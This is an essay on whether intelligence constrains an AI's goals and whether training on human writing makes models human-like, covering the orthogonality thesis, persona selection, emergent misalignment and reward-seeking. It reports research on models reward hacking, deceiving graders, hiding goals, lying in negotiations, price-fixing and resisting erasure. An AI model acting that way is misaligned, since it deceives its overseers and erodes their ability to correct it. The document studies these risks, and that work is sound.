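We would have less need to follow a machine's reasoning if we knew that any sufficiently intelligent agent would come to care about the right things. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". If so, intelligence doesn't guarantee good values. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, nearly every point would stand for a possible agent. Bostrom's examples include a superintelligent machine that wants only to make paperclips and one that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

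Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at choosing means to an end, which is narrower than wisdom or good sense. He illustrates the difference with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't mind future pain if it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes he hates the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be superb at planning around it, for example by scheduling painful dental work for Tuesdays.

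### Hume on reason and ends

The Scottish philosopher David Hume defended a broader version of this idea in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), where he wrote that "reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". We use reason to find out what is true and how to get what we want, but in Hume's view it can't by itself make us want anything. He even said that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

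New facts can still change what we do. Someone who wants gin will put the glass down when they learn it contains gasoline, but only because they already wanted gin, not poison. The manager can tell the wholesaler's agent that the wholesaler's trucks wake her at four in the morning. On Hume's account, that will change what the agent does only if it already wants something that her sleep affects.

The orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. Bostrom points out that an agent might have a desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring them.

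### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong gives the most detailed defense of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He begins by admitting that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be less capable won't stay capable for long. An agent would also be crippled by a goal so complicated that it needs twenty years to check what the goal is. Armstrong sets such goals aside and argues in three steps that intelligence barely constrains which other goals an agent can have.

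Capable agents with almost any goal are possible in theory. AIXI is a mathematical recipe for an agent that collects as much reward as it can in whatever environment it meets. The reward can be for anything measurable without changing the recipe. No real computer could run AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power. But we can imagine using it to design a smaller agent that could run on a real computer and would pursue the same goal. If it could succeed, that smaller agent is possible in our world. Anyone who disagrees has to say that for some goals, no amount of design, training or evolution could produce a capable agent, and that even a rich human society desperate to achieve such a goal would be no good at it.

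The second step is that if people can build human-level AI, they can give it a huge range of goals. Human goals alone range from a saint's to a serial killer's. Armstrong extends the range with the example of a man with a gun to his head, who will put all his ability into a task that means nothing to him. We could build the gunman and the threatened man into one machine, with a simple part that measures progress toward a goal and a clever part that works toward it to avoid being erased. The machine as a whole would then pursue whatever the simple part measured.

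The third step extends this to machines more intelligent than we are. The goals of such machines could converge on a few, however they started out, only if every designer who wanted a different goal failed to prevent it. Armstrong also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions accurately. A human-level machine with any goal could ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the one that best served its goal. Together they would amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal, so a critic of the thesis has to explain why nobody could build an oracle.

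Some oracles wise enough to be useful might refuse to help a poisoner, but as an objection to the thesis this works only if all of them would refuse, including those whose builders had tried hard to prevent it. The poisoner could also break the plan into harmless-looking questions about chemistry and delivery times. Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for machines that people could actually build, not to have proved it, and that seems fair.

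### Possible, easy or likely?

People who cite the orthogonality thesis may have any of three claims in mind:

- every pairing of intelligence and goals is possible;
- every pairing is equally easy to build;
- every pairing is equally likely to come about.

An online essay, *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, argues that supporters often defend the claim about possibility and then rely on a claim about likelihood. In an informal poll for the essay, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. When the author reworded the question, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible, so the original wording may have caused some of the confusion.

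Armstrong's argument supports the claim about possibility. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* argues for something closer to equal ease. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and we would still remember to eat. Yudkowsky infers that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan just as well, without having a twisted or defective mind.

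If Yudkowsky is right, a strange goal needn't make an agent worse at planning. Giving the agent that goal is a separate problem, and some goals may be much harder to instill than others. Bostrom, for example, expects a machine that counts sand to be easier to build than one with human values.

Some evidence comes from real machines. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that reinforcement learning can make a system excel at almost any scoring rule, provided the points aren't too rare. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game. Dung suggests that the scoring rule determines such a system's goals. That may be too simple, because the agent that earned its points by reaching a coin learned to go right instead. Dung also leaves open whether every scoring rule could produce a machine that handles many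 kinds of complex tasks in the real world.

None of these arguments supports the claim that all pairings are equally likely. Developers don't choose goals at random, and hardly any want to build a machine that would wipe us out. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* suggests that a machine might be unable to model social behavior well without acquiring some sense of social responsibility. Armstrong describes the practical lesson as a warning to designers that intelligence alone won't give their machine good goals. That warning is useful, but it doesn't tell them how likely bad goals are.

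### Are cleverer minds usually better?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe use "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis, however, is about skill at reaching a given goal. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether it was worth doing, and stop. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that surpassed us in general intelligence couldn't do the same.

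Dung replies that it probably could but might not want to, because an agent has reason to protect its final goals. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) also defends the standard argument against Müller and Cannon.

Müller and Cannon observe that people often revise their goals when two of them conflict and they have to decide which matters more. A machine with a single goal has nothing to weigh it against. How much human reflection should reassure us about machines therefore depends partly on whether a machine has one overriding goal or, like us, several that can conflict.

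Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, which is some evidence that intelligence and good values go together in people. Armstrong's examples of scientists who behaved badly include two who did support them, the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, but two exceptions don't refute a claim about most scientists. However, many scientists of the time were Jewish or had Jewish colleagues, so they had reasons besides intelligence to oppose the Nazis. They also all had human brains and childhoods, which a machine would not have.

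A biological version of the objection is that intelligence never develops without values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because knowledge and values evolved together in living things, each serving survival and growth. A bee, for example, learns the colors of flowers because it needs nectar. This is a good reason to expect a creature's values to shape what it learns, but those values needn't include concern for other species. Wolves also evolved intelligence and values together, and their values don't include the welfare of sheep.

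### Does reason require respect for others?

Immanuel Kant's followers make a bolder claim, that a rational agent has to respect other agents or contradict itself. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth gave an unusually explicit argument for this in *Reason and Morality* (1978). In outline, it goes like this:

1. An agent acts for purposes that it considers worth pursuing.
2. It can't pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so it must consider these necessary.
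3. It must therefore hold that others ought not to take them away.
4. Its ground for saying so is simply that it is an agent with purposes. Every other agent has the same ground, so it must accept that it ought not to take away their freedom and well-being either.

If this argument works, it applies to any agent, whether evolution or a company produced it. If the wholesaler's agent insists that the manager ought not to revoke its access to the ordering system because its plans depend on it, the agent has to admit that she has plans too.

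The problem is step 3. The agent can want to keep its access, and take precautions, without believing that anyone *ought* to let it. A chess player protects her queen without thinking her opponent has a duty to spare it. Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maker could choose its actions by answering only factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce. It wouldn't disagree with us about the value of human life, because it would never consider the matter. Since it doesn't claim that others owe it anything, consistency can't force it to accept that it owes them the same.

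A Kantian can answer that such a machine isn't really an agent, or isn't fully rational, because it never considers whether anything is a good reason for acting. That may be true, but the machine could still run the warehouse. To conclude that the manager is safe, the Kantian would have to show that a machine with this defect would also be bad at achieving its goals.

### Knowing what is right and not caring

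Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, a machine might discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones. AI agents have already found mistakes that mathematicians had missed in published proofs, and a better moral reasoner might see through excuses that we have accepted for centuries. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that a machine could adopt objective moral values voluntarily, because any rational agent might recognize them as binding.

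According to the same paper, moral laws, unlike physical ones, can be broken. Someone may know that a promise is binding and break it anyway. The realist therefore also needs the premise that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Philosophers call this moral internalism.

Dung credits Häggström with combining these ideas into an objection to the orthogonality thesis, one of several that *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) examines. The objection is that a superintelligence will know moral truths if they exist and a good enough reasoner can know them, and will want to act on them if moral judgments motivate. Both main premises have respectable support. In a 2020 survey of philosophers specializing in the foundations of ethics, 65 percent accepted or leaned toward realism, while 41 percent accepted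 or leaned toward internalism and 45 percent were against it. At most 41 percent therefore hold both views, and probably fewer, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

We can test the argument on the wholesaler's agent. Suppose it writes a faultless memo explaining why it is wrong to wake the manager at four in the morning to save eleven minutes of driving, then sends the trucks anyway. A follower of Hume can say that the agent knows what is right but doesn't care. A strict internalist has to say that the agent doesn't really judge the deliveries to be wrong, and only uses "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong.

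Dung points out that internalism makes no difference to how a machine will behave. Internalism is a view about when to call something a moral judgment, and it doesn't imply that an intelligent machine will start making such judgments. Many internalists also hold a weaker version, on which moral judgments motivate only people who are, for example, psychologically normal, and a machine may not meet that condition.

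Internalism is reassuring only if a machine without genuine moral concern would also be worse at other things. According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, developers couldn't easily remove a machine's moral concern and keep its competence. This is a claim about how minds develop, so experiments could support or refute it, and it might be true of only some designs.

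Present systems make it easier to imagine a machine that understands human values without caring about them. *Artificial Persons* (2026) considers the American philosopher John Rawls's view that a sense of justice involves understanding, applying and acting from principles of justice. The paper finds a strong initial case that today's language models can reliably follow specified norms. Outsiders can test whether a model understands and applies a principle, but acting *from* it requires the right kind of motive, which good behavior alone can't establish.

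### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Hume's side also has to explain how an agent's original goal could survive everything the agent learns as it becomes vastly more intelligent. The physicist Max Tegmark gives the example of a machine whose task is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It encourages kindness and churchgoing until it understands people completely and finds that there is no such thing as a soul. Its goal then no longer refers to anything, and its original instructions may not determine what it should want instead.

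Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, bases an objection to the orthogonality thesis on ontological crises, which are changes in someone's picture of reality that leave them unsure how their old values apply. Gillis argues that people get through such crises because they hold many loosely connected perspectives, whose values can shift and merge. A machine capable of pioneering science would need similar flexibility, so its values would be open to change. A machine that stayed rigidly devoted to paperclips could not make the discoveries that would let it take over the world.

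How serious this is depends on the goal. We learned from physics that a table is mostly empty space, and we still use tables as before. A goal about paperclips would probably survive a scientific revolution better than a goal about souls. A machine might also do brilliant science with one flexible part while another part kept count of the paperclips, much like Armstrong's gunman and victim.

Even if Gillis is right, a machine's values might not change in our favor. He thinks they might become "weirdly alien". *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, another online essay, also accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality. It argues only that a machine that kept reflecting on and improving itself wouldn't stay tied to a crude goal from training. But a machine that could abandon a goal like making paperclips could also lose the concern for people that its developers had worked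 hard to give it.

### Would the right values suit us?

An agent that converged on the correct values might still disappoint us. In an essay for Oxford University Press, the philosopher Tim Mulgan argues that a machine can be reliably friendly only if it understands from the inside what it is like to have goals that others can thwart. Such a machine would have to be a rational agent, and if Kant was right, the values of rational agents converge. Mulgan imagines this happening through the desire for knowledge, which every rational agent has. In trying to understand the universe completely, superintelligent machines might discover a God or a cosmic purpose that transformed their desires.

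But humans might have no part in that purpose. Machines designed to be friendly could conclude that we don't matter and reluctantly set us aside. Mulgan adds that our efforts to make them friendly could leave us worse off, since a simpler machine incapable of such reflection would never have reached that conclusion.

The disagreement could also be much more ordinary. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) warns that even genuinely moral artificial agents might not share our values. For example, the wholesaler's agent might decide that selling eggs from caged hens is wrong and cancel the order. Many people would agree with it, but the manager would still have no eggs to sell on Monday.

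Moral truths, if there are any, could be useful even if they don't motivate anyone by themselves. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* raises the possibility that developers could identify them and build machines that care about them. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with this, since it allows a highly intelligent agent to care about either people or paperclips. But the caring would have to come from something other than intelligence, such as the text a model learns from or the behavior its developers reward.

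## Does training on human writing make a machine human-like?

If a machine can pick up concern for people from text, it probably does so in pretraining, when it learns to predict letters, novels, manuals and forum arguments. People with ordinary human worries wrote most of these, and a model can't predict them well without some grasp of what the writers wanted. But a model can predict what a kind person would say without being kind.

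### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author. All three researchers work at Anthropic, and they credit the idea to several earlier writers. During pretraining, the model learns to simulate a wide range of characters, or personas, based on real people, fictional people and the machines in stories. In one example story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, before any post-training, continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. To do that, it had to keep track of what David wanted and what Linda didn't know.

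A model at this stage can already serve as a crude assistant. Developers write the opening of a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, and the model continues it as it would any other script. Post-training then reinforces some of the assistant's lines and discourages others. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training mostly fills in the personality, beliefs and aims of a character that the model can already play. If so, the wholesaler's agent would be a character with a job in purchasing, and how it treated the manager would depend on what sort of character it was.

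This account predicts how training in one area will affect behavior in others. If developers train a model to give a certain reply, the assistant should become more like whoever would give that reply. One model that learned to use archaic bird names began to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. The two subjects have little to do with each other, but a writer who uses the old bird names is probably writing in the nineteenth century.

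### Insecure code

A more worrying case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. None of the examples expressed any wish to hurt people. The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20 percent of the time, and in some of them it said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The retrained model gave them much less often on a broader set of questions.

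The researchers also trained a copy on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user said the security holes were for a computer security class. This copy almost never gave such answers. Developers now use this method, called "inoculation prompting". Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting and doesn't make the child a bully the way praise for real bullying would.

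Made-up numbers can show how this could work. Suppose the model initially assigns a 98 percent probability to the assistant being a careful programmer, who leaves a security hole in one program out of 100, and a 2 percent probability to it being a saboteur, who leaves one in every second program. After one insecure program, the two are about equally likely. After another, the saboteur is about 50 times more likely. But if the user asked for insecure code, either character would have written it, so the code isn't evidence for either.

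A merely careless programmer would also leave security holes, without wanting to rule the world. That may be why GPT-4o still answered most questions normally after its training. The calculation treats training as weighing evidence. Marks and colleagues consider this roughly right but too strict as a full description.

A model can also learn about its character without seeing any examples of its behavior. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but not on any German replies. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German.

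### Villains inside the network

Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the source of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o and found a feature, which they called the "toxic persona", that was more active in the misaligned versions. Misbehavior increased when they strengthened the feature and decreased when they suppressed it. The same feature was active when the model processed quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. So training on insecure code seems to have activated a type of character the model had already learned.

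The helpful assistant appears to have a similar origin. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in several models' internal activity that separates the assistant from other characters. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Pushing a model's activity away from the assistant along this direction made it seem to respond as though it were no longer an AI assistant.

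Some of the behavioral evidence is odder. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", it continued with "making paperclips". The model more likely completed the sentence with a goal that suits an AI in a story, since it is hard to see how Anthropic's training could have given it the goal of making paperclips. That is the best-known secret goal for a fictional AI, through Bostrom's example and its many retellings.

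Marks and colleagues point out that the internal evidence may be biased, because features a model learned from human text may be easier for researchers to recognize than ones it acquired later. If so, this would partly explain why researchers keep finding human-like characters. Post-trained models have some features of their own, though in one comparison these made up less than 1 percent of the total.

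### Bad writing

Language models sometimes make mistakes that a human-like character shouldn't, such as saying that 9.11 is more than 9.9. Marks and colleagues answer this objection with another comparison to fiction. Suppose a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, may not know the right temperature, or may be using the digits to send a coded message that has nothing to do with the character. Only the coded message would count against the idea that the author is trying to portray a person. When a model miscounts the Rs in "strawberry", the most likely explanation is that the model, as the character's author, doesn't know the right number.

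Marks and colleagues explain a stranger case in much the same way. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then apologized and said it was correct. They guess that the model had two incompatible ideas of the assistant, one as someone who knows arithmetic and the other as someone who says no to questions that look like tricks.

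These explanations are plausible, but they make the account hard to refute, because human-like behavior supports it and other behavior can be attributed to the model's lack of skill. We could test it better by predicting what will happen as models improve. If the odd mistakes come from a lack of skill, they should fade while the assistant's apparent intentions stay recognizably human. Intentions that become stranger as the mistakes disappear would be evidence against the account.

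### Who is behind the character?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether a language model might use the character it plays to pursue aims of its own, as an actor playing Hamlet could have the prince call for higher pay for actors. If the character is the only source of aims in the system, developers need to get only the character right, but its good behavior is much less reassuring if the network underneath has its own aims.

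A popular drawing of the more alarming possibility shows a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, holding up a smiling mask. The monster represents the network, and the mask represents the assistant. On this view, the network plays the assistant only because doing so serves its own purposes, which we may not understand, and it could one day stop. The opposite view treats the network as a simulator and the assistant as a person inside the simulation. The simulator, like the laws of physics, has no wishes about what happens to that person.

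One position in between is that a simple mechanism for choosing characters could pursue an aim that none of the characters has. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth as he knows it, and Alice would never have to answer, but the user would still be deceived.

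One experiment counts against the purest version of the simulator view. Researchers wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue the *user's* text. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many such pairs of tasks, it favored the outcome the assistant would prefer, whereas the same model before post-training was close to even.

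A neutral simulator has no reason to bias the user's coin flip. The result could come from a system that shares the assistant's preferences, or from a simulator that lets the assistant's traits leak into everything it writes. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the matter, but they argue that training should tend to reuse characters, because adapting an agent that already works is easier than building a new kind from nothing. Evolution similarly made wings, flippers and hands out of the same forelimb bones.

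That argument depends on the model having characters to reuse and being given tasks that suit them. AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, yet it became extremely good at pursuing a goal. Marks and colleagues accept that much heavier post-training could create aims that don't belong to any character, especially in jobs for which human writing offers no example, such as running hundreds of factories directly.

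### An alien upbringing

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues in *An Alien Mind* that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, so we can't assume that it follows human principles or extends them to new situations as a person would. Developers train a model by repeating a simple adjustment an enormous number of times. The result can simulate parts of human behavior without having grown up as a human does.

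The essay distinguishes goal alignment, whether an AI tries to do its assigned task, from value alignment, whether it can act well on broad principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict. Suppose the manager tells the wholesaler's agent to cut costs and forgets to mention the growers' contracts. Goal alignment may be enough to make the agent look for savings, but the agent needs something like values to see that it shouldn't save money by cheating the growers.

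Pachocki's example of a failure is an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents obeyed a limit on manipulating people, but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what they had learned in other settings. This way of generalizing isn't necessarily alien, since people also follow one rule scrupulously while ignoring its purpose. For example, an employee might never lie to a customer but pad every expense claim.

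Pachocki's more specific objection to relying on human-like characters is that training can corrupt a model's decent reasoning. Developers can encourage a model to think in generally decent ways and then train it hard on very difficult objectives. If decent thoughts hinder success, the model can learn to distort them. Its reasoning still sounds principled but always justifies whatever the objective requires. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

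Marks and colleagues also think heavier training might weaken their account, so the disagreement is mostly about how soon and by how much. It seemed to them that the account predicted models' behavior as well in 2025 as it had before, though developers greatly expanded post-training that year. Pachocki was writing in September 2026, after another year of that expansion.

### Ice cream and natural selection

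Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training an AI to behave as we want will give it preferences that nobody intended. Their main example is human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on their genes, and it produced creatures who like sweet and fatty food, which helped them survive when such food was scarce. Their descendants invented ice cream, and then sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. They also invented contraception. Someone who knew only what natural selection rewards would have struggled to predict any of this.

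AI training might have a similar result. Developers reward behavior, and the model ends up with whatever preferences happened to produce that behavior during training. Once the model is powerful enough to create new options, it may satisfy those preferences in ways that don't involve humans. For example, a chatbot that learned to delight its users might prefer artificial conversation partners that are easier to delight, as we may prefer sucralose to fruit.

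Quintin Pope, one of the best-known critics of the comparison, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) and a related essay that it matches up the wrong things. Natural selection selects genes rather than training individual people. Those genes set up how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and each brain then learns from its own life. Prehistoric humans had no preference for ice cream, and modern humans like it because they ate some and their brains rewarded them. This looks more like a mind learning to want what it was rewarded for than a mind forming a bizarre preference in a new environment.

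Developers also have advantages over natural selection. If they see a model pursuing the equivalent of ice cream, they can change the reward. Evolution couldn't intervene when people invented ice cream. Developers can also correct a model at almost every word, while natural selection acts on little more than how many surviving children a person has. And a language model starts with countless descriptions of people who care about each other, but our ancestors couldn't imitate creatures devoted to spreading their genes because they had no examples of them.

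Pope's objections weaken the analogy as a prediction of what training will produce, but part of its warning still holds. Developers can correct only the preferences they notice, and a preference may not show until the model has an opportunity it never had in training. Selective breeding is perhaps a closer comparison, because breeders watch the animals and choose among them. Breeders who wanted friendly animals got friendly dogs, but they also got pugs that struggle to breathe, because they selected for flat faces without considering airways.

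### How human does a safe machine have to be?

Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that a machine could be safe without sharing our preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about strange preferences is most serious for a machine that remakes the world to suit itself, because we could then lose everything over even a small difference in taste. In Carlsmith's view, a safe machine's motives only have to generalize well enough for it to turn down opportunities to go rogue in the situations it actually encounters. They don't have to resemble a good person's motives in every imaginable case.

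The visitor who returns borrowed grain on the promised day is safe to lend to, however odd its reasons. Similarly, the wholesaler's agent might leave the manager's access alone because it has a non-human dislike of changing anyone's permissions. She could accept that if the dislike still stopped it when changing her permissions would save the company a million dollars.

It is hard to know how an agent would act if it had a real chance to take control. Its behavior in tests supports conclusions about similar situations, but nobody can safely rehearse that one. If the agent's reasons are human-like, we can at least use our experience of people to guess when those reasons might fail. We have no such experience with a motive like a distaste for changing permissions. So even if Carlsmith is right that safe motives can be alien, human-like ones would be easier to judge.

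### What reinforcement learning selects for

Whether heavy training wears away what a model inherited from human text depends on what the training reinforces. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means scoring well by doing something the designers didn't intend, while reward-seeking means working out what will score well and acting on it. A game-playing program that circles forever to collect points is reward hacking, though it has no concept of reward. A model that decides not to cheat on a programming test because the grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

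The second kind of model is hard to detect, since it acts like a well-meaning one whenever the grader rewards good conduct. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They made two copies of a model and gave each different false beliefs. One copy read thousands of invented memos, news articles and transcripts in which the automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy read the reverse. The choice doesn't affect how a program runs. If each copy then tends to use the marks it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

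The researchers used this indirect method because a model that read the grader's preference in its instructions might have treated the situation as a test. If the documents had described only the grader, the model might have attributed the same preference to everyone else. The documents never described AIs acting on these preferences, so the model had no examples to imitate. To check the method, the researchers trained three other models to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

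They then applied it to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant only to improve capability and came before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users or leadership. Their choices between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

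The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was more honest than the early one only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

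This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model's good behavior depend on who is scoring it. But the trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and the documents may have favored one authority in ways nobody noticed. OpenAI also gave o3 safety training before releasing it, which may have removed the tendency or hidden it. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. That was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

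### Why variety might matter

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, may help to explain when reward-seeking spreads. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research describe "trait selection decomposition", a mathematical way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several models and training setups. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, training on more varied exercises will favor strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

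Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a model does 1,000 exercises, all of one kind. Training has 1,000 chances to reinforce a trick that works only on that kind, and just as many to reinforce the general habit of asking what the grader wants. If the exercises are spread evenly over 100 kinds, each trick gets only ten chances, but the habit still gets 1,000. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety can likewise make reasoning about reward dominate even if it starts out very rare, though the rarer it is at the start, the more variety it takes.

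Trying to do what the user wants works across varied training tasks if the graders are good, but so does trying to satisfy the grader, so variety alone doesn't determine which habit a model learns. Much depends on how often the two call for different behaviour in training, and on which is more common to begin with, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls one result of this "rich-get-richer". A trait that is more common at the start gets more chances to earn reward, so its lead grows. What a model inherits from human writing could therefore matter more under heavy training, if the right traits are the more common ones at the start.

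Developers can also reward good traits directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education, rewarding traits including truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behavior, including in areas they hadn't trained on, and the improvement held up when people tried to undermine it. Reinforcement learning evidently strengthens good traits when it rewards them, rather than eroding them.

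### A few changed decisions

Even when reinforcement learning greatly improves a model's results, the model may still solve problems mostly as it did before. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared mathematical reasoning in models before and after such training. The researchers had the original model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4 percent of the time. This recovered 90.5 percent of the gain in accuracy.

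Even if a machine keeps most of the traits it inherited from human writing, the few decisions that later training changes can matter a great deal. For example, an AI purchasing agent might write the manager a thousand polite words in the style it learned from human letters. Later training might have changed only whether it mentions that the local growers' order never went out.

*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, an online essay, argues that strong reinforcement learning does more than choose among human-like characters. Its evidence is that a model's written reasoning can become hard to read under such training, which we wouldn't expect if training only made the model more like one character and less like another. But the model's final answers may still express a human-like character even if its reasoning doesn't.

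Characters also seem to keep mattering during reinforcement learning. The persona selection model suggests that if a model learns to cheat on its exercises, the assistant will become more like a cheat in general. Anthropic reported that reward hacking produced broader misalignment in its models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to repeat this with openly available models and training methods. The models consistently learned to hack their rewards, and some then behaved very badly on some tests, but the effect was not consistently large. Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Its average shift toward the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that rewarded cheating on tests.

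Reward-seeking is a very human trait. Most of us have known a student who cares only about what will be on the exam, or an employee who works hard only when the boss is in the room. So the late version of o3 may have lost some honesty without becoming less human-like.

### Human-like and kind

Human writing contains many examples of treating people badly, including the letters of slave owners, the speeches of dictators and advice on how to get ahead by flattering people and then dropping them. A model that learned to predict this writing can imitate the behavior in it. In a simulation, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit, and it agreed with its competitors to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs, behavior that human examples are enough to explain.

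Marks and colleagues find it hopeful that such faults are familiar. If their account is right, dangerous behavior will come from traits we know how to recognize, such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, and researchers can look for those traits inside the network. But people can recognize these traits in a tyrant and still be unable to stop him. A machine with ordinary human resentment and far more power than any human could be worse for us than a less human-like machine that reliably leaves us alone.

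Developers can try to improve the portrayals of AIs in a model's training text. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of malign ones made it behave worse. Marks and colleagues suggest writing more stories in which AIs behave admirably, since a model that draws on examples of AIs will otherwise draw on characters like the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

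Some of the traits developers would like to add are not very human, such as being comfortable with being switched off or modified, or with having no lasting memory. If a wholesaler's human buyer learned that the company would erase her on Monday, she would fight it as hard as she could, and we would think no less of her. Her manager would hope that an AI agent doing the same job would accept the news.

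## When would an agent have reason to remove humans or ignore them?

An AI agent that buys vegetables might resist being erased because it can't order any once it is gone, even if it lacks a human buyer's wish to live. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI system would tend to protect itself, guard its goals against changes and gather resources, unless its designers took care to prevent this.

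### A chess robot's reasons

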